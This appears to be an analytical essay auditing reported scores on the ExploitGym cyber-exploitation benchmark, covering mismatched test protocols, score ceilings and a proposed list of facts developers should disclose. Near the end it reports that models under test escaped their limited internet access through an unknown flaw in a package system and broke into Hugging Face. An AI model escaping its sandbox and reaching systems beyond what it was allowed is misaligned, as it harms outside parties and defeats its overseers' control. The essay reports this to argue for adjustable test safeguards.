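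A more lenient judge probably can't by itself explain the higher score that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5. If every flag that GPT-5.5 captured in the paper's evaluation had counted, it would have scored 23.4%, still below OpenAI's 25.95%.

The paper's comparison of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 wasn't fully matched either. Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions, and Anthropic helped to run it. Both judges checked GPT-5.5's successes, and people settled any disagreements.

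### What survives the audit

We can conclude that GPT-6 Cyber exploited close to half of the flaws under OpenAI's conditions and that Mythos Preview exploited at least 17% under the authors' conditions. We can also conclude that GPT-6 Cyber outperformed GPT-5.6-Cyber, assuming OpenAI tested both models the same way.

The bounding argument can't show that GPT-6 Cyber beats Mythos Preview, because the apparent winner probably had the larger budget. June's results show how such a comparison can mislead. OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.5 was 25.95% and the authors' figure for Mythos Preview was 17.5%, but Mythos Preview did better when the authors gave both models two hours.

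GPT-6 Cyber is probably ahead despite the different protocols. Mythos Preview was also run with a six-hour limit, and it was still solving new tasks when the time ran out. But across all the experiments, including those longer runs, the agents together exploited 239 different flaws. Even if Mythos Preview had exploited every one, it would have scored only 26.6%.

Linking the tests through GPT-5.5, the only model both sides ran, supports the same conclusion. It gives Mythos Preview an estimated score of about 32% under OpenAI's June conditions, where GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5%, and OpenAI has since released two cyber models that it reports as better. The estimate depends on a single shared model, and Mythos Preview may gain more from extra time than GPT-5.5 does. It also compares a specialised model from November with a general one from April, so even an exact estimate wouldn't rank the two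 companies.

### "Nearly three times as good"

The multiple of 2.8 is unreliable. GPT-5.5's score roughly doubled between the paper's run and OpenAI's, so a change of protocol could account for much of that multiple.

The ratio between two models' results can change with the test conditions, even when one tester runs both models. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview had 1.3 times as many successes as GPT-5.5 with defences off and 2.1 times as many with them on. It led in both cases, but any statement about the size of its lead should specify the conditions. GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux kernel, where it led by 22 to 12 with defences off and by 8 to 3 with them on.

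The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the flaws can be exploited at all. If so, GPT-6 Cyber has already exploited 69–81% of the exploitable flaws, and a later model could raise the score by at most about 12 to 22 points.

This ceiling affects how large an improvement looks. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI describes the rise from 32.1% to 48.5% as a 51% relative improvement. The same two scores support several other descriptions:

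| Measure | GPT-5.6-Cyber | GPT-6 Cyber | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all flaws exploited | 32.1% | 48.5% | Up by 51% |
| Share of all flaws missed | 67.9% | 51.5% | Down by 24% |
| Share missed that could be exploited, if the ceiling is 65% | 32.9% | 16.5% | Down by 50% |

All three are correct, but none measures how much more dangerous or useful the model is. If the remaining flaws are much harder than the ones already solved, a small rise in the score could reflect a large gain in skill. Developers should publish the two scores and leave out the multiple, unless it compares quantities with natural units, such as cost per success.

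### A minimum reporting list

Most of the uncertainty in the audit comes from facts that OpenAI must have had when it ran the test. A developer that publishes a cyber score should publish these with it:

- The exact model build, its access tier and its reasoning setting.
- The version of the benchmark, the number of tasks and the names of any left out.
- The state of the target, including which defences were on and what the agent could reach over the network.
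- Everything the agent received, including prompts and instruction files written for one model.
- The harness and its version, with the number of set-ups tried before the reported one.
- The caps on time, tokens and money, and the share of attempts that hit each cap.
- The number of attempts per task and the rule for combining them.
- The judge, with the number of successes before and after its review and the number that people checked.
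- Refusals, cheating and technical failures, each counted separately.
- The score of at least one older model in the same set-up, preferably one that a rival has also run.

Wang and colleagues provide nearly all of this for ExploitGym, including each harness's version number, but they give no costs for Mythos Preview. OpenAI's account of its own ExploitGym run covers the benchmark version, the number of tasks, the network and the material supplied. It omits the size of the token cap, the number of attempts and the identity of the judge.

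OpenAI discloses more about how it ran other tests in the same document. It reports five attempts per flaw on ExploitBench and explains how it combines them. On SRE-Bench, a test of analysing programs without their source code, it gives results for one attempt and for four, and counts the tokens from all four. With four attempts, Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. Another developer could copy the SRE-Bench protocol much more easily than the one for ExploitGym.

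Public bodies have pressed for parts of this list. AISI wants testers to publish their budgets, and CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, wants them to share sample records. The last item would help most with comparisons between rivals, because a shared older model shows how much of a gap comes from the set-up. People outside OpenAI could see that the change of protocol nearly doubled a score only because GPT-5.5 was in both ExploitGym runs.

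### Cost, secrecy and gaming

Most of the list would cost a developer little, since it already knows, for example, how many attempts it made. Only running the older model would be expensive. GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task in the published run, so all 898 tasks would cost about $31,000 and a random sample of 200 about $6,900. The sample would give a standard error of about three points, small enough to detect a doubling. But the older model has to be reasonably good at the test. GLM-5.1 would cost under $6,000 for the full set, but it exploited only four flaws, too few to show how much a new set-up helps.

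Secrecy is a better reason to withhold tasks than to withhold test conditions. OpenAI's internal Sandbox Bench consists almost entirely of unpatched flaws, so OpenAI doesn't name the software. It still reports that Astra solved ten of the 22 challenges and Sol solved one, and that the challenges are of three kinds. ExploitGym needs less secrecy because it includes only flaws that software maintainers had already patched.

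Developers may also want to protect commercial information. A detailed prompt or a custom harness can be valuable, and a developer could reasonably show those to an outside auditor instead of publishing them. A competitor would probably gain little from knowing the number of attempts or the name of the judge. Token counts reveal something about a model's efficiency, but OpenAI already plots its ExploitGym scores against them.

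The most serious objection to a single compulsory protocol is that developers would tune their models to its prompt and time limit, gradually making the scores a poorer guide to performance under other conditions. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that using one set of instructions may favour one model by accident. A reporting list avoids part of this problem because developers can choose their own set-up. They can still choose which results to publish, so the list works best alongside tests run by outsiders on new tasks.

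A fixed protocol can also become unsafe. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July while being tested on ExploitGym. Their internet access was limited, but an agent escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the system that supplied software packages. The later version of ExploitGym keeps agents offline and blocks such downloads. If the protocol had been fixed in May, every later tester would have had to keep a download route open. Testers need to be able to close such a route immediately, then rerun an older model to measure how the change affects scores.
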